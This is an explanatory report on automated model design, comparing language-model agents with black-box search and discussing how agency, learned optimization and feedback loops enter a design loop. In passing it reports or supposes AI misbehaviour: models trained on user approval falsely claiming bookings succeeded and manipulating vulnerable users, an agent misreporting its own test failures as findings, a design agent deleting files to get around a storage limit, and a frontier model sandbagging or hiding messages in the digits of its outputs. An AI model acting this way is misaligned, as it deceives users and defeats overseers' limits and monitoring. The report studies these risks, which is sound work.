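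The agent rewrites the part of the training software that generates practice answers, so that about a quarter of them follow the validation rule. In the same turn, it removes the larger logic puzzles from its training data, leaving 6,398, and sorts its mathematics problems by source. It then launches a job to build the new dataset and stops the current training run after 2 hours and 40 minutes. Training later resumes with the new code.

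This may be a real improvement or may only fit the model to the validation procedure, depending on how people will use the model. A human researcher could reasonably have made the same decision, but AlphaEvolve's proposer could not, because the decision involved stopping a job, changing the data and rewriting the training software together.

| | ASI-Evolve | Athanor |
|---|---|---|
| Who controls the loop | A fixed pipeline that calls several language models | The agent, which also sets the events that wake it |
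| What the proposer knows | General knowledge, retrieved research, and past programs with written analyses | General knowledge, training logs, model answers and the training software's code |
| What it may execute | It writes complete programs, which the Engineer runs | Commands, new programs, data jobs, and the starting and stopping of training runs |
| What it remembers | An archive of experiments and a store of prior knowledge | A saved workspace, logs and watches on future events |
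| Who owns the evaluator | The user, though language models supply some scores | Validation covers six tasks; the agent adds its own diagnostic programs |

An agent can run much of the development loop without controlling how its results are measured. In *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes* (2026), agents with different specialties propose changes, edit code and respond to crashes without human involvement during the search. An external evaluator measures every submitted trial. In one run, a systems agent traced slow training to the software that computed attention. The agent needed information about the running system to make this diagnosis, but it did not need control over the final score.

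Developers can also put one kind of searcher inside another. Google Cloud's *Use AlphaEvolve* describes how a user can ask a coding assistant to set up an AlphaEvolve experiment, run the evaluation loop and add the best result to the user's code. The assistant and the proposer inside AlphaEvolve could be copies of the same language model. Even then, the proposer could only return edits to the marked blocks, while the assistant could run commands, change other files and start the next experiment.

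## Do design agents find better models than black-box search?

Ferreira and colleagues tested code-editing language models on Karpathy's overnight task in March 2026, and the strongest one tied with TPE, a black-box method from 2011. Both started from the same training script and had the same GPU time, so the comparison tests the premise that the best searchers understand what they change. Language models look better on some other tasks, and how the two approaches compare depends heavily on whether anyone can list the useful options in advance.

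### Nine methods on one task

Ferreira and colleagues compared the four classical methods from the earlier table with four that rely on a language model and one hybrid. The 24 hours in each of the three runs did not include the time the language models took to produce proposals, which gave the methods that use them a slight advantage.

Three of the language-model methods chose values for the same 14 settings as the classical methods. One suggested the next trial based on the list of past trials. The other two were versions of LLAMBO, a form of Bayesian optimization in which a language model replaces the Gaussian process and predicts how well untried values will perform. The fourth method rewrote the training script.

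This code editor had less freedom than Karpathy's original agent. For each trial, it received the best script so far and a record of past experiments, and it returned a complete new script, which an ordinary program then ran. It had no tools, so it could not investigate a crash or look up a paper. The experiment therefore tests the benefits of the editor's knowledge and a wide search space better than it tests the benefits of agency.

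Most runs used the open-weight language model Qwen3.5, with 0.8 billion or 27 billion parameters. Ferreira and colleagues also tried stronger models, including Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, as the code editor and in the hybrid, which they call Centaur. In the table, lower losses are better, and the spread is the standard deviation across runs.

| Method | Average best loss | Spread | Trials that ran out of memory |
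|---|---|---|---|
| Centaur, Opus 4.6 | 0.9739 | 0.0012 | 17% |
| Centaur, Qwen 27B | 0.9763 | 0.0005 | 15% |
| Centaur, Qwen 0.8B | 0.9766 | 0.0008 | 13% |
| Centaur, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.9767 | 0.0013 | 20% |
| TPE | 0.9768 | 0.0019 | 11% |
| Code editor, Opus 4.6 | 0.9770 | 0.0027 | 5% |
| SMAC | 0.9778 | 0.0020 | 36% |
| CMA-ES | 0.9785 | 0.0036 | 16% |
| Code editor, Qwen 27B | 0.9814 | 0.0046 | 12% |
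| Code editor, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.9826 | 0.0004 | 3% |
| LLAMBO, original design | 0.9862 | 0.0041 | 48% |
| Random search | 0.9873 | 0.0021 | 56% |
| LLAMBO, later version | 0.9882 | 0.0012 | 61% |
| Language model choosing 14 settings, Qwen 27B | 0.9904 | 0.0002 | 1% |
| Code editor, Qwen 0.8B | 0.9910 | 0.0001 | 19% |

Many of the gaps between the top methods are smaller than the spread between runs of the same method. CMA-ES ranged from 0.9741 in its best run to 0.9829 in its worst, so a single run isn't enough to judge it. The gap between TPE and the Opus 4.6 code editor is 0.0002, less than a tenth of the code editor's spread. Both beat random search by about 0.010, which is several times the spread and almost certainly a real difference.

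Centaur's lead is harder to judge. With Opus 4.6, it beat TPE by 0.0029, more than the spread of either method. But each method had only three runs, and by a standard t-test, two equally good methods would show a gap at least this large in roughly 15 percent of such experiments. Ferreira and colleagues also conclude that a 0.8-billion-parameter model is enough for Centaur to outperform every classical method, but with that model its lead over TPE was only 0.0002, which is effectively a tie.

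### Why knowledge didn't help with 14 settings

The language models that chose values for the 14 settings did worse than TPE, even though they had knowledge of what a learning rate is and a written warning about memory, and TPE had neither. Ferreira and colleagues think that small and mid-sized language models have trouble keeping track of a long series of trials. TPE and CMA-ES use each crash to adjust where they sample next, while a language model has to work out which regions cause crashes again each time from a growing list of numbers.

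LLAMBO's memory failures are the main evidence for this explanation. The original design showed the language model which trials had crashed, but 48 percent of its trials still ran out of memory, a rate not much better than random search's. The later version's 61 percent failure rate is weaker evidence because that version doesn't show failed trials to the model that makes the predictions.

By contrast, only 1 percent of the simplest language-model method's trials ran out of memory, but it hardly explored. With every setting rescaled from 0 to 1, consecutive trials were 0.057 apart on average, compared with 0.413 for TPE. After nearly 290 trials, it had lowered the loss from about 0.991 to 0.9904. Karpathy's starting values were sensible, and the model may have treated them as nearly optimal.

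Avoiding crashes was therefore neither sufficient nor strictly necessary for a good result. SMAC lost more than a third of its trials and still came within 0.001 of TPE. The successful methods all moved a long way from the starting design and used the scores to decide which designs to try next.

These results may not hold for stronger language models. Ferreira and colleagues did not have Opus 4.6 or Gemini 3.1 Pro choose the 14 settings on their own, and they turned off Qwen's extended reasoning. Increasing model size from 0.8 to 27 billion parameters barely helped with the 14 settings, but a much more capable model might do better.

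### Letting the language model rewrite the code

When the language model could edit the script, its ability mattered much more. The 0.8-billion-parameter model barely improved on the starting loss, while the 27-billion-parameter model improved on it by about 0.010. A small, fast version of Gemini 3.1 wrote code that failed in 87 to 94 percent of its trials, mostly because of programming errors. The stronger models ran out of memory less often, in 3 to 5 percent of trials, so they seem to have estimated reasonably well how much memory their code would need before running it.

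Even so, being able to change anything in the script gave Opus 4.6 no advantage over TPE, which could adjust only 14 numeric settings. People had already made the most important choices for both. The script contained a good network and a modern optimizer, and the 14 settings were those its author had put at the top for easy adjustment.

Language models have also improved since March, while TPE has not. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot study by the AI evaluation organization METR, randomly assigned people to speed up a fine-tuning script with either Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours of active work to match what the others achieved in eight. By November, Anthropic had released Fable 5.2, which set a record on the research group Epoch AI's capabilities index (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, *The Epoch Brief*, 2026). A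 current model could plausibly beat TPE on the overnight task, though METR's result depends on people and AI working together and concerns speed, not the quality of the trained model.

Code editing has a clearer advantage when the task doesn't come with a well-prepared script. *AIRA_2* (2026) tests a research agent on a set of Kaggle competitions, where contestants build predictive models from a given dataset. It reports an average percentile rank of 81.5 after 24 hours, compared with 72.7 for the strongest rival system. With 72 hours, the rank rose only to 83.1. The models built for these competitions are narrow ones of the kind this debate is about, and building one involves many choices that are hard to list in advance, such as how to clean the data and which models to combine. The result does not show how a conventional AutoML program would have done with the same computing time.

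The best agent can also vary by objective. *Auto-Research Arena* (2026) compares research agents on nine objectives that involve making language models more efficient without losing quality. The agent programs had different strengths, and noisy measurements made small differences between them unreliable.

### Centaur: a language model for three trials in ten

Centaur is designed to combine a language model's knowledge with the record-keeping of CMA-ES. CMA-ES proposes a design in every trial. In about 30 percent of trials, the language model receives that proposal along with the mean, step size and covariance matrix behind it, the five best designs so far and the last 20 trials. It can then replace the proposal with its own. CMA-ES updates its search using the result either way.

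In one trial, CMA-ES proposed long-range attention in every layer, a batch of 61 sequences and a total batch of 133,143 tokens. The language model switched to short-range attention, which uses less memory, and changed the batch sizes to 64 and 131,072, powers of two that suit GPU hardware. It also raised one of the learning rates from 0.208 to 0.3. The resulting design was the best of that run up to that point.

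The language model almost always replaced the proposal when it could, but its own proposals were no more successful. In the run with that example, it made 88 of the 275 proposals and produced 6 of the 24 improvements. CMA-ES made the other 187 proposals and produced 18 improvements, a slightly higher rate. With the Qwen models, Centaur mainly made results more consistent. The spread between runs fell from 0.0036 for CMA-ES alone to 0.0005 with the 27-billion-parameter model, so the language model may have helped mainly by improving runs that had started badly.

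None of the nine methods replaced the language model's suggestions with random changes or simple rules, such as rounding to powers of two, so it is hard to know how much of the benefit required a language model. The good result with the 0.8-billion-parameter model, which was nearly useless as a code editor, suggests that some of the benefit did not. But Opus 4.6 improved Centaur's average by another 0.0024 over the 27-billion-parameter model without reducing crashes or running many more trials, which suggests that Opus's proposals were better.

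Giving the language model most of the trials made the results much worse. When the 27-billion-parameter model took 80 percent of them, the average loss was 0.9902, about the same as when it chose the settings alone. At 10 percent, Centaur with the 0.8-billion-parameter model reached 0.9744, close to the Opus 4.6 result. These figures come from only two runs each, and picking the best of several percentages favours lucky results, but the increase in loss at 80 percent is too large to be noise.

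Centaur had the best average in the experiment. It uses a frontier language model but can only return 14 values, so it cannot edit files.

### Adding statistics to code editing

*Large Discovery Models* (Yu, Song and colleagues, August 2026) used a similar combination but let the language model write whole training programs. A statistical model, updated after every experiment, predicts the score of each candidate program and how uncertain that prediction is. A rule like expected improvement uses both numbers to decide which candidates the language model should refine and which to train.

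On Karpathy's task, this system reduced the loss about 2.4 times as much as a language model that learned only by reflecting on its results. Both started from the same point and used the same type of GPU. Yu and colleagues also report that the system beat the best published result for the task. The comparison with the language model left out classical search, but their test on designing molecules included it. On a measure of how well a set of molecules balances several goals, the combined system scored 62 percent higher than the language model alone and 63 percent higher than Bayesian optimization alone.

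The two single methods were thus about equally far behind the combination. *Agentic Neural Architecture Search* (2026) gives a likely reason. A language model's proposals are close to independent samples, so they do not systematically test how several design choices interact. Conventional search does this well, but someone must first define a bounded space for it. Together, these studies are fairly good evidence that a language model's knowledge improves a search when a separate component tracks the statistics, but they do not show that the model should also run the search.

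### Can an agent improve the way a model learns?

*AI4AI-Bench* (Chi, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents can improve a training algorithm, which is different from tuning a training script. It uses ten research code repositories, each containing a different kind of training algorithm. One fine-tunes a model to write code, another uses reinforcement learning to teach a model to solve Sokoban puzzles, and a third removes 70 percent of a language model's weights while trying to keep it accurate.

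Every task follows the same procedure:

1. The agent has four hours on one GPU to read the code, change it and test ideas with a quick proxy metric.
2. It submits only source code, without any weights it has trained.
3. The researchers run the submitted code from scratch for up to twelve hours.
4. An evaluator that the agent never had access to scores the resulting model.
5. The repository's original code goes through the same run and evaluation for comparison.

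The clean restart ensures that the submitted code can produce the model. The hidden evaluator prevents the agent from choosing among its ideas by their final scores. The separation is incomplete because some proxy metrics use part of the final test data. In one task, the agent can measure its progress on 512 of the 2,985 final test pairs.

To compare tasks that use different metrics, Chi and colleagues gave the original algorithm a score of 0.1 and a perfect result a score of 1. Above 0.1, the formula is:

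$$\text{score} = 0.1 + 0.9\,\frac{\varphi(x)-\varphi(x_b)}{\varphi(x^*)-\varphi(x_b)}$$

Here *x* is the submission's result, *x_b* is the original algorithm's result and *x\** is the best value the metric can take. The function φ leaves most metrics unchanged but replaces perplexity with its negative logarithm. In the weight-removal task, the original method had a perplexity of 53.4, and the best submissions reached 13.0. The logarithm fell from 3.98 to 2.56, which is 36 percent of the way to zero and gives a score of 0.42.

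Chi and colleagues tested six systems at several levels of reasoning effort, 29 configurations in all. The average score was 0.166. Claude Opus 5 did best, with an average of 0.250. These scores are better than they look because the top of the scale is often impossible to reach. For example, a perplexity of 1 would require a model to predict every word of the test text with certainty. More worryingly, 124 of the 290 attempts scored below 0.1, which means the agent either made the algorithm worse or failed to deliver a working model.

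The successes were also concentrated in a few tasks. In the Sokoban task, the original algorithm solved 17 percent of puzzles, and five configurations reached 100 percent. The successful agents replaced reinforcement learning with imitation by generating puzzles, labelling each step with the best move and training the model on those labels. In the weight-removal task, 27 of the 29 configurations beat the original method, some of them by adding a round of training, which the original lacks. Some of that improvement probably came from extra computation. Without these two tasks, the average score falls to about 0.12. For the code-writing model, only two configurations scored above the original algorithm, one of them by a tenth of a percentage point.

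### Most agents tuned settings

Chi and colleagues used a language model to classify what the agents had changed in the code of 263 submissions. In 141 of them, the agent had changed only how training ran, such as its length, its learning rate or which saved model to keep. A classical tuner could have made many of these changes if someone had listed the settings. In the other 122, the agent had changed how the model learns, through its loss function, its update rule, its training data or the signals it learns from.

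Submissions that changed how the model learns averaged 0.226, and the rest averaged 0.126. The gap is more than four times its standard error, and it remains without the Sokoban task, at 0.182 against 0.128. But stronger systems made this kind of change more often, so some of the gap may reflect their ability.

When the researchers raised reasoning effort from the lowest to the highest level, the share of submissions that changed how the model learns rose from 8 to 64 percent, and the average score rose from 0.094 to 0.196. With more effort, agents also ran more tests and submitted working code more often, so the changes to how the model learns probably explain only part of the improvement.

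AI4AI-Bench does not include a black-box searcher, and a fair one would be hard to build. In the Sokoban task, TPE could have tuned the reinforcement-learning settings indefinitely without trying imitation, because no setting switches from reinforcement learning to imitation. Anyone who thought to add that option would have done most of the inventive work themselves. On tasks like this, an agent that understands the code has an advantage over black-box search, even if it uses that advantage less than half the time.

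### Inventing a new method

Agents have done worse when the goal is to match a new idea from human researchers. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an Epoch AI test based on Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a recent training technique in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The agents had not seen the paper that introduced it. Their best method achieved 15 percent of the technique's improvement, after experiments that used thousands of dollars of GPU time. The test covers only one human invention, chosen because it worked, so the standard is high.

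Black-box search has been surprisingly good at inventing algorithms. Random edits and selection produced the Lion optimizer, although that search used far more computing than the agents in AI4AI-Bench had, and people did part of the design work. No experiment has compared the two approaches on equal terms, so we can't yet conclude that finding new algorithms requires understanding. Understanding probably does let a search succeed with much less computing.

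Some research has no score to optimize, so black-box search can't be used. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (2026) describes a test in which agents had six days and thousands of dollars for computing and model use to try to answer the main questions of two unpublished AI papers. The papers' original authors reviewed both attempts and rejected them. The agents had proposed some impressive directions but dropped them after tests on poor or artificial data, and they never fundamentally changed their approach after the first day. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the agents' papers and may have preferred their own methods, but many of the weaknesses they found also appeared in the agents' logs.

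Epoch AI found similar problems when it gave models tasks from its own work. In one pilot experiment, described in *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), GPT-6 Astra allowed the models it was testing too few tokens, so 22 percent of runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models. A November follow-up, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), found that none of six models met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas and stay with their first attempt. A design agent with the same weaknesses could mistake a fault in its evaluator for a discovery about its designs.

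### Choosing a searcher for the task

A developer who can list the important settings and their ranges has little reason to use a design agent. TPE costs almost nothing to run, and a developer who wants more than TPE offers can add a language model that only suggests values. A developer building the small image classifier is in this position, because decades of research have already produced good networks and training methods for this kind of image.

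Code editing helps more when the existing code is poor, or when the best change is one nobody thought to list. The developer needs a strong language model for this, and the results so far favour pairing it with a statistical method that decides which of its proposals to train. Neither Ferreira and colleagues nor Yu and colleagues tested whether the language model also needs to launch its own experiments.

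Knowledgeable agents are the most promising way to search for new learning algorithms when computing time is short, but they are still unreliable. The argument for a hazardous designer is strongest here, because the search space has to be wide and the designer has to understand it. However, few developers of narrow models need a new learning algorithm, and those who do can usually wait for someone else to publish one.

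## Where does agency enter: the search, the proposer or the product?

CMA-ES and a frontier language model are general optimizers in different senses. CMA-ES accepts almost any objective, so the same algorithm can tune the learning rate of an image classifier or the shape of an antenna. A frontier language model can draw on knowledge of many domains and, given tools, act in them, for example by reading a training log, finding the fault and restarting the job.

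The worry about dangerous designers applies only to the second kind of generality. Moving CMA-ES from classifiers to antennas gives it new scores to optimize but no knowledge of either. Agency could still enter the development loop through a proposer that acquired it in training, or through a search that produces a model that behaves like an agent even though nobody asked for one.

### Selection and control

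The question is difficult partly because "optimizer" covers two different things, which Abram Demski's *Selection vs Control* calls selection and control. Simulated annealing, a search algorithm, is an example of selection. It constructs a candidate, evaluates it and tries another. It can try any option at any time, trying one does not change how good the others are, and only the final choice matters.

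A heat-seeking missile is an example of control. It flies a single path, and each turn affects which turns are possible afterwards. According to a later post, *Control vs Selection*, finding the same target by selection would require a device that could teleport to any point in space and back.

Searching for a small image classifier is selection. Trying a bad cell wastes a training run but doesn't affect the accuracy of the next cell. Tuning a news recommender on live readers is closer to control, because the articles it shows today can affect who visits tomorrow.

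Search and control often occur inside each other. A chess program controls the course of a game, in which it can't take back a move, but it picks each move by searching through many possible ones. A search algorithm also has to control how it uses computing time, since it can't recover the time used on a poor trial. Demski notes that some search algorithms therefore build a model of how scores vary across the search space and may even use it to plan their next trial. The Gaussian process in Bayesian optimization is a model of this kind.

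Demski orders examples from bottle caps through thermostats, plants and guided missiles to chess programs. He suspects that things become agent-like somewhere before the chess program, and so before explicit search. A powerful controller that does no search could still pursue the wrong target and do serious harm, though not by planning a deception.

### What does the system recover from?

In *The ground of optimization*, Alex Flint defines an optimizing system as a physical system that tends to move from a wide range of starting states, called the basin of attraction, toward a much smaller set of target states, and keeps doing so when something disturbs it. This test doesn't depend on finding a search or a goal inside any part of the system.

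Flint's simplest example is a program that finds the square root of two by gradient descent. It minimizes (*x*² − 2)², taking small steps downhill from a first guess of 1. If someone changes the guess to 3 while the program is running, the next step moves it to 2.916, and the program still reaches about 1.414. Most programs would crash or give a wrong answer after such interference. However, the basin is smaller than Flint suggests, since a negative guess leads to minus the square root of two.

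A team of builders shut in with materials and a blueprint is also an optimizing system, because they will replace a wall that someone removes overnight. A satellite is not, because a push puts it into a new orbit and it does not tend to return to the old one. Flint classes a network that recognizes faces in a single pass from input to output as an AI system but not an optimizing system.

Even a ball rolling to the bottom of a valley meets the definition of an optimizing system, so being one is not dangerous in itself. The range of disturbances the system can overcome matters more. Flint adds a robot whose goal is to get the ball to the bottom. A barrier across the slope would stop a ball rolling by itself, but a capable robot would lift the ball over it.

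A classical tuner resembles the ball. If someone overwrites the mean that CMA-ES has stored, later scores will usually pull it back toward good designs. But if someone fills the disk so that no training run can finish, the tuner keeps recording crashes. A design agent is more like the robot, and might delete some old files and carry on. That is useful if the disk filled up by accident, but it would be a problem if an administrator had set a storage limit to stop the run.

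Flint also warns against assuming that one part of a system must be doing the optimizing. A person working to earn money needs a functioning liver, but it makes little sense to ask whether the liver is optimizing for money. AlphaEvolve is similarly hard to divide up because it relies on a controller, a language model and an evaluator, and none of them would produce better programs alone. A loop can therefore behave more like an agent than any of its components does.

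### What the search and the proposer contribute

Black-box search contributes steady pressure toward higher scores. CMA-ES, one such method, has no world model. None of the numbers it stores represent an operating system, a person or being switched off, so it could not plan to avoid being switched off. But it could still select a design with a harmful side effect if that design scored well.

A language model brings many more capabilities to the loop, most of them unrelated to the task. A developer who wants an image classifier gets a proposer that can also manage servers, write persuasive email and make plans. Gwern had thought the idea that a tool AI might contain dangerous planning was mostly theoretical until GPT-3, trained only to predict text, proved good at imitating agents.

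The proposer's habits also come from its earlier training. The tendency to settle on a first attempt, which Epoch AI observed in its own tests, would affect a search for classifiers as much as any other search. How much the knowledge and habits matter depends on what the software around the model lets it do.

### Could the product become an optimizer?

The third way agency can enter is through the product itself. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) distinguish between what a system has been optimized for and what, if anything, it optimizes for. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle because a person searched for a shape that would do so, but the cap itself does not search for anything. Similarly, training has made errors rare in most image classifiers, but they do not generally search through possible answers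 when they label a picture.

Some trained networks could run their own search, for example by predicting the results of several plans and choosing the best. Hubinger and colleagues call such a network a mesa-optimizer and the process that trained it the base optimizer. They reserve "meta-optimizer" for a system whose assigned task is optimization, such as one that tunes the training process. DiscoRL's developers set out to find a rule for training agents, so the learned rule is not a mesa-optimizer in their sense.

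Developers choose the base optimizer's objective but don't directly choose a mesa-optimizer's. Suppose an agent is trained to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. It may have learned to look for doors or for red things, and its training score would be perfect either way. In a maze with blue doors and red furniture, an agent that had learned to look for red things would navigate skilfully to the furniture. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains that the same thing can happen whenever gradient descent trains a flexible model, including one that predicts the next word.

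#### When would training favor a search?

Hubinger and colleagues, in *Conditions for Mesa-Optimization*, give a toy model of when a network with its own search should do better than one with fixed rules. They measure optimization in bits, where each bit halves the number of remaining options. Suppose the base optimizer can supply *P* bits in total, and the environment contains *N* kinds of situation that each need a different response. Building a network that can supply *x* bits of search by itself costs *f*(*x*) bits. The optimization available in each situation is then:

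$$\frac{P - f(x)}{N} + x$$

Suppose *P* is 1,000, and building a network that supplies 10 bits uses 500 of it. With 10 kinds of situation, fixed rules get 100 bits per kind and the searching network gets 60. With 1,000 kinds, fixed rules get 1 bit per kind and the searching network gets 10.5. The searching network gets more bits than fixed rules once there are more than 50 kinds.

Hubinger and colleagues suggest several other conditions that make a mesa-optimizer more likely:

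- The network can carry out a wide range of computations and can store intermediate results.
- Training favors compact solutions, since a short search routine can replace a long list of rules.
- The task involves predicting people, who are themselves optimizers.

They expect penalties on running time to make a model less likely to learn to search, because training can work out good rules in advance. Restricting each model to a narrow task should also help, as should giving it a hand-written search routine so that it has less need to learn its own. They present all of this as hypothesis, and a developer cannot use it to estimate how likely a particular network is to contain a search.

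The ten-class image classifier meets few of these conditions. It sorts pictures into fixed classes, takes the same number of steps for each picture and stores nothing between them. An architecture searcher could change this if its search space included memory and repeated computation. Hubinger and colleagues raise a further concern about searchers that, unlike a search for one cell on one dataset, learn a single policy for creating architectures for many different problems. Such a searcher influences each network only indirectly, as DNA influences a brain, which may push it towards compact, general solutions.

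Drexler expects cost pressure to remove abilities that a task doesn't need, which is a reason to doubt that agents will arise by accident. But pressure to make a model smaller could favor a search routine if that routine helps with the task.

#### What researchers have found inside networks

In 2019 Hubinger and colleagues expected mesa-optimization mainly in systems more advanced than those of the time, but researchers have since found planning in some quite small systems. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) describes how a network trained to play Sokoban plans its moves. Sokoban is a box-pushing puzzle that requires thinking several moves ahead. The network is recurrent, meaning it passes information from one step of its computation to the next. This lets it store intermediate results, which is one of the conditions that favor mesa-optimization.

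Other networks solve problems that seem to require an algorithm, but they don't use one. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) contrasts the evidence of planning in Sokoban with a study in which networks did arithmetic by combining many rules of thumb. The paper itself studies a chess network that has learned to look ahead, but whose learned priors can override the result of looking ahead. Finding a search inside a network is therefore not enough to predict what the network will do.

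These results make accidental search more plausible than it was in 2019. They are weaker evidence for the more worrying claim that the search serves the wrong objective, because the planning in Sokoban helped solve the puzzle the researchers had set.

### An outer loop that rewarded foresight

A product can also act as if it were planning ahead even when it contains no search. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) produced this behavior by adding an outer loop around ordinary learners. Their experiment bears directly on automated tuning.

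Krueger and colleagues studied learners that change their own data. A news recommender can become more accurate by predicting clicks better, or by driving away readers whose clicks are hard to predict. They call the second effect auto-induced distributional shift. When a behavior would improve a learner's performance, they call the incentive for it revealed if the learner would pick up the behavior and hidden if it would not.

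To test this, they built a game in which an agent plays the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. These are the rewards:

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last time | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated last time | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always earns half a point more in the current step, but constant defection earns −0.5 per step in the long run, compared with 0 for constant cooperation. The researchers wanted agents that ignored the long run, so an agent passed the test by defecting. Each agent was a single adjustable probability of defecting, and it learned only from the reward of the current step.

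The outer loop was population-based training, which tunes hyperparameters while many learners train in parallel. At regular intervals, it ranks the learners and replaces the worst fifth with copies of learners from the best fifth, including their weights and settings. It then randomly changes the settings, which here meant the learning rate. The ranking used the reward from the last step of the interval.

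Without the outer loop, the agents almost always passed. With it, they often learned to cooperate, especially when the population was large and the intervals were short. The researchers had not changed the rewards, and no agent had gained any ability to look ahead. Cooperative agents tended to be in a better position when the outer loop ranked the population, so it copied them.

Cooperation spread even when the outer loop acted after every step, so looking at a longer stretch of time is only part of the explanation. A lone defector among cooperators gains half a point once. If it defects again, it loses half a point while the cooperators still get 0, so it falls to the bottom of the ranking. An agent's present behavior therefore suggests what it did just before, and the ranking rewards agents for their recent past.

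Two control experiments separated these effects. Krueger and colleagues replaced population-based training with an outer loop that maximized total reward over each interval, and cooperation appeared only when intervals were longer than one step. They also tested Q-learning without an outer loop. Q-learning is a standard method that estimates the value of each action. It settled into cooperation in 10 of 30 runs, but only after they gave it a particular starting state and an artificial first memory.

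A second test used prediction instead of rewards. The learner had to predict two random numbers that both averaged zero. If it predicted more than 0.5 for the second number, the first would be exactly zero in the next round. Such a prediction adds at least 0.25 to the expected squared error in the current round but removes the first number's variance from the next. Learners trained with plain gradient descent predicted zero. Under population-based training with a large population, learners often predicted more than 0.5 for the second number.

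#### A simulated news site

Krueger and colleagues then built a simple model of a news site with ten types of reader and ten types of article. Readers became more interested in whatever the site showed them, and they visited more often the more they liked what they saw. Each of the 20 recommenders was a small neural network that learned to predict clicks. All the outer loop did was copy the more accurate recommenders over the less accurate ones every ten steps.

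Adding the outer loop improved accuracy, but readers' interests changed faster and further than without it. The audience also changed faster, and after a few hundred steps it usually consisted of a single type of reader. The extra shift appeared only among recommenders with more than 60 percent accuracy. Below that level, there was less shift with the outer loop than with ordinary training, so a test on weak recommenders would have missed the problem.

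The researchers also tried a remedy called context swapping, which moves learners between copies of the environment so that each one's investment in the future benefits another. It nearly eliminated the unwanted behavior in the two simple tests, except in some cases with small populations and short intervals. It did not help on the news site, probably because the copies had developed different audiences, so a good recommender for one was no longer good for another.

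The news site is a crude model, and its designers built in the ways readers could change. The experiments still show that a developer can alter a learner's behavior by adding a tuner, without changing the objective. Population-based training is unusually well suited to this because it copies trained weights and intervenes many times during a run. Bayesian optimization, which chooses settings and then waits for the result, has less influence over how the learner turns out.

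Whether a search can gain by shifting the data also depends on the task. The pictures in CIFAR-10 stay the same whatever a classifier predicts, so a searcher has no shift to exploit. A demand forecast, however, can affect sales. A shop that orders stock according to a forecast can't sell more than it ordered, so a low forecast can help make itself true. A tuner that ranked forecasters on live sales data might favor those that forecast too low.

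### What later work adds

Later experiments found stronger effects in language models. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, repeatedly trained an 8-billion-parameter model on approval or disapproval from simulated users. In one task, the model had to book tickets with a tool that always failed, and users tended to respond badly when it reported the failure. Within a few rounds of training, the model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded or to talk users out of the trip.

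In another task, users described a harmful habit to a chatbot therapist. When only 2 percent of users would reward encouragement, the model learned to recognize them from their background and encourage their habit, while giving the others proper advice. Adding safety data to the training barely reduced the harmful behavior but improved scores on safety tests. Filtering the training conversations with another language model worked somewhat better but sometimes led to subtler manipulation.

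This training had no outer loop, and it rewarded approval directly, so the incentive was easy to see. The users were also language models, some of which the researchers had designed to be easy to exploit. The more troubling finding for automated design may be that when Williams and colleagues let the trained models write private notes, the models often justified whatever the training had rewarded. A developer could rent a language model with habits like these as a proposer and see no sign of them in a classifier's accuracy.

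Conditions for this kind of feedback are becoming more common. *Statistical Inference under Performativity* (2026) points out that self-improving language-model systems influence which prompts and answers go into their own training data. Each update can change the data for the next one.

Feedback does not have to run out of control, however. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, considers a video site that predicts how long people will watch and gives videos with high predictions more prominence. Suppose the actual watch time is α times a video's quality *f\** plus β times the site's own prediction. If the site retrains on the results with a penalty δ on large predictions, the prediction *f* changes from one round to the next as follows:

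$$f_{t+1} = \frac{\alpha}{1+\delta}\, f^{*} + \frac{\beta}{1+\delta}\, f_t$$

With α = 0.1 and β = 2, the site's influence is twenty times that of quality. Without a penalty, predictions roughly double every round. With a penalty of 4, each round keeps 40 percent of the previous prediction, and the predictions settle at one thirtieth of *f\**. These predictions are a fifth of the actual watch times, but they rank the videos correctly by quality.

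Hardt's result requires that some part of the outcome does not depend on the model and the model's influence has a fairly simple form. It also concerns a single predictor that retrains on whatever data it gets. Krueger and colleagues added a second process that chose between learners based on how things went after they acted, and Hardt's proof does not cover this selection process.

### Four hard cases

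For borderline cases, it is more useful to ask what a searcher models, what it can do, how far ahead it plans and what persists from one trial to the next, because labels such as "tool" and "agent" give little help.

| | What does it model? | What can it do? | How far ahead does it plan? | What persists? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CMA-ES tuning a computer network | How scores vary with settings | Change the listed settings on a live network | The next batch of trials | Its search distribution, and any effects on the network |
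| A frontier model that returns 14 numbers | Code, computers and people | Choose 14 values within fixed ranges | Possibly many trials | The trial history in its prompt |
| An evolved program with file access | Nothing at first | Read and change the files it can reach | Not at all, unless planning evolves | Surviving programs, and files left behind |
| A person using grid search | The task, the workplace and much else | Anything the person's access allows | Months or years | Memory, notes and relationships |

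Suppose a developer uses CMA-ES to tune a few settings of a training job, including how much of the office's bandwidth it may use, and scores the results on training speed. CMA-ES will probably raise the job's bandwidth use and slow down everyone else's connection. It has no model of these colleagues and no intention of harming them. The harm comes from a search space that includes a shared resource and a score that leaves out the other users. A fixed cap on bandwidth would solve the problem, because none of the settings CMA-ES can change would get around it.

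Claude Opus 4.6, a frontier model, understood far more than CMA-ES when it took part in Centaur's search, but it could only return values for 14 settings. It could not have acted on a plan to gain access to other machines by choosing a learning rate. It could, however, have chosen poor settings on purpose. In principle, it could also have left messages for its later calls in the last digits of its numbers, since Centaur's prompt included the 20 most recent trials. That memory would be very limited, but it means the model's restricted output did not completely rule out planning across trials.

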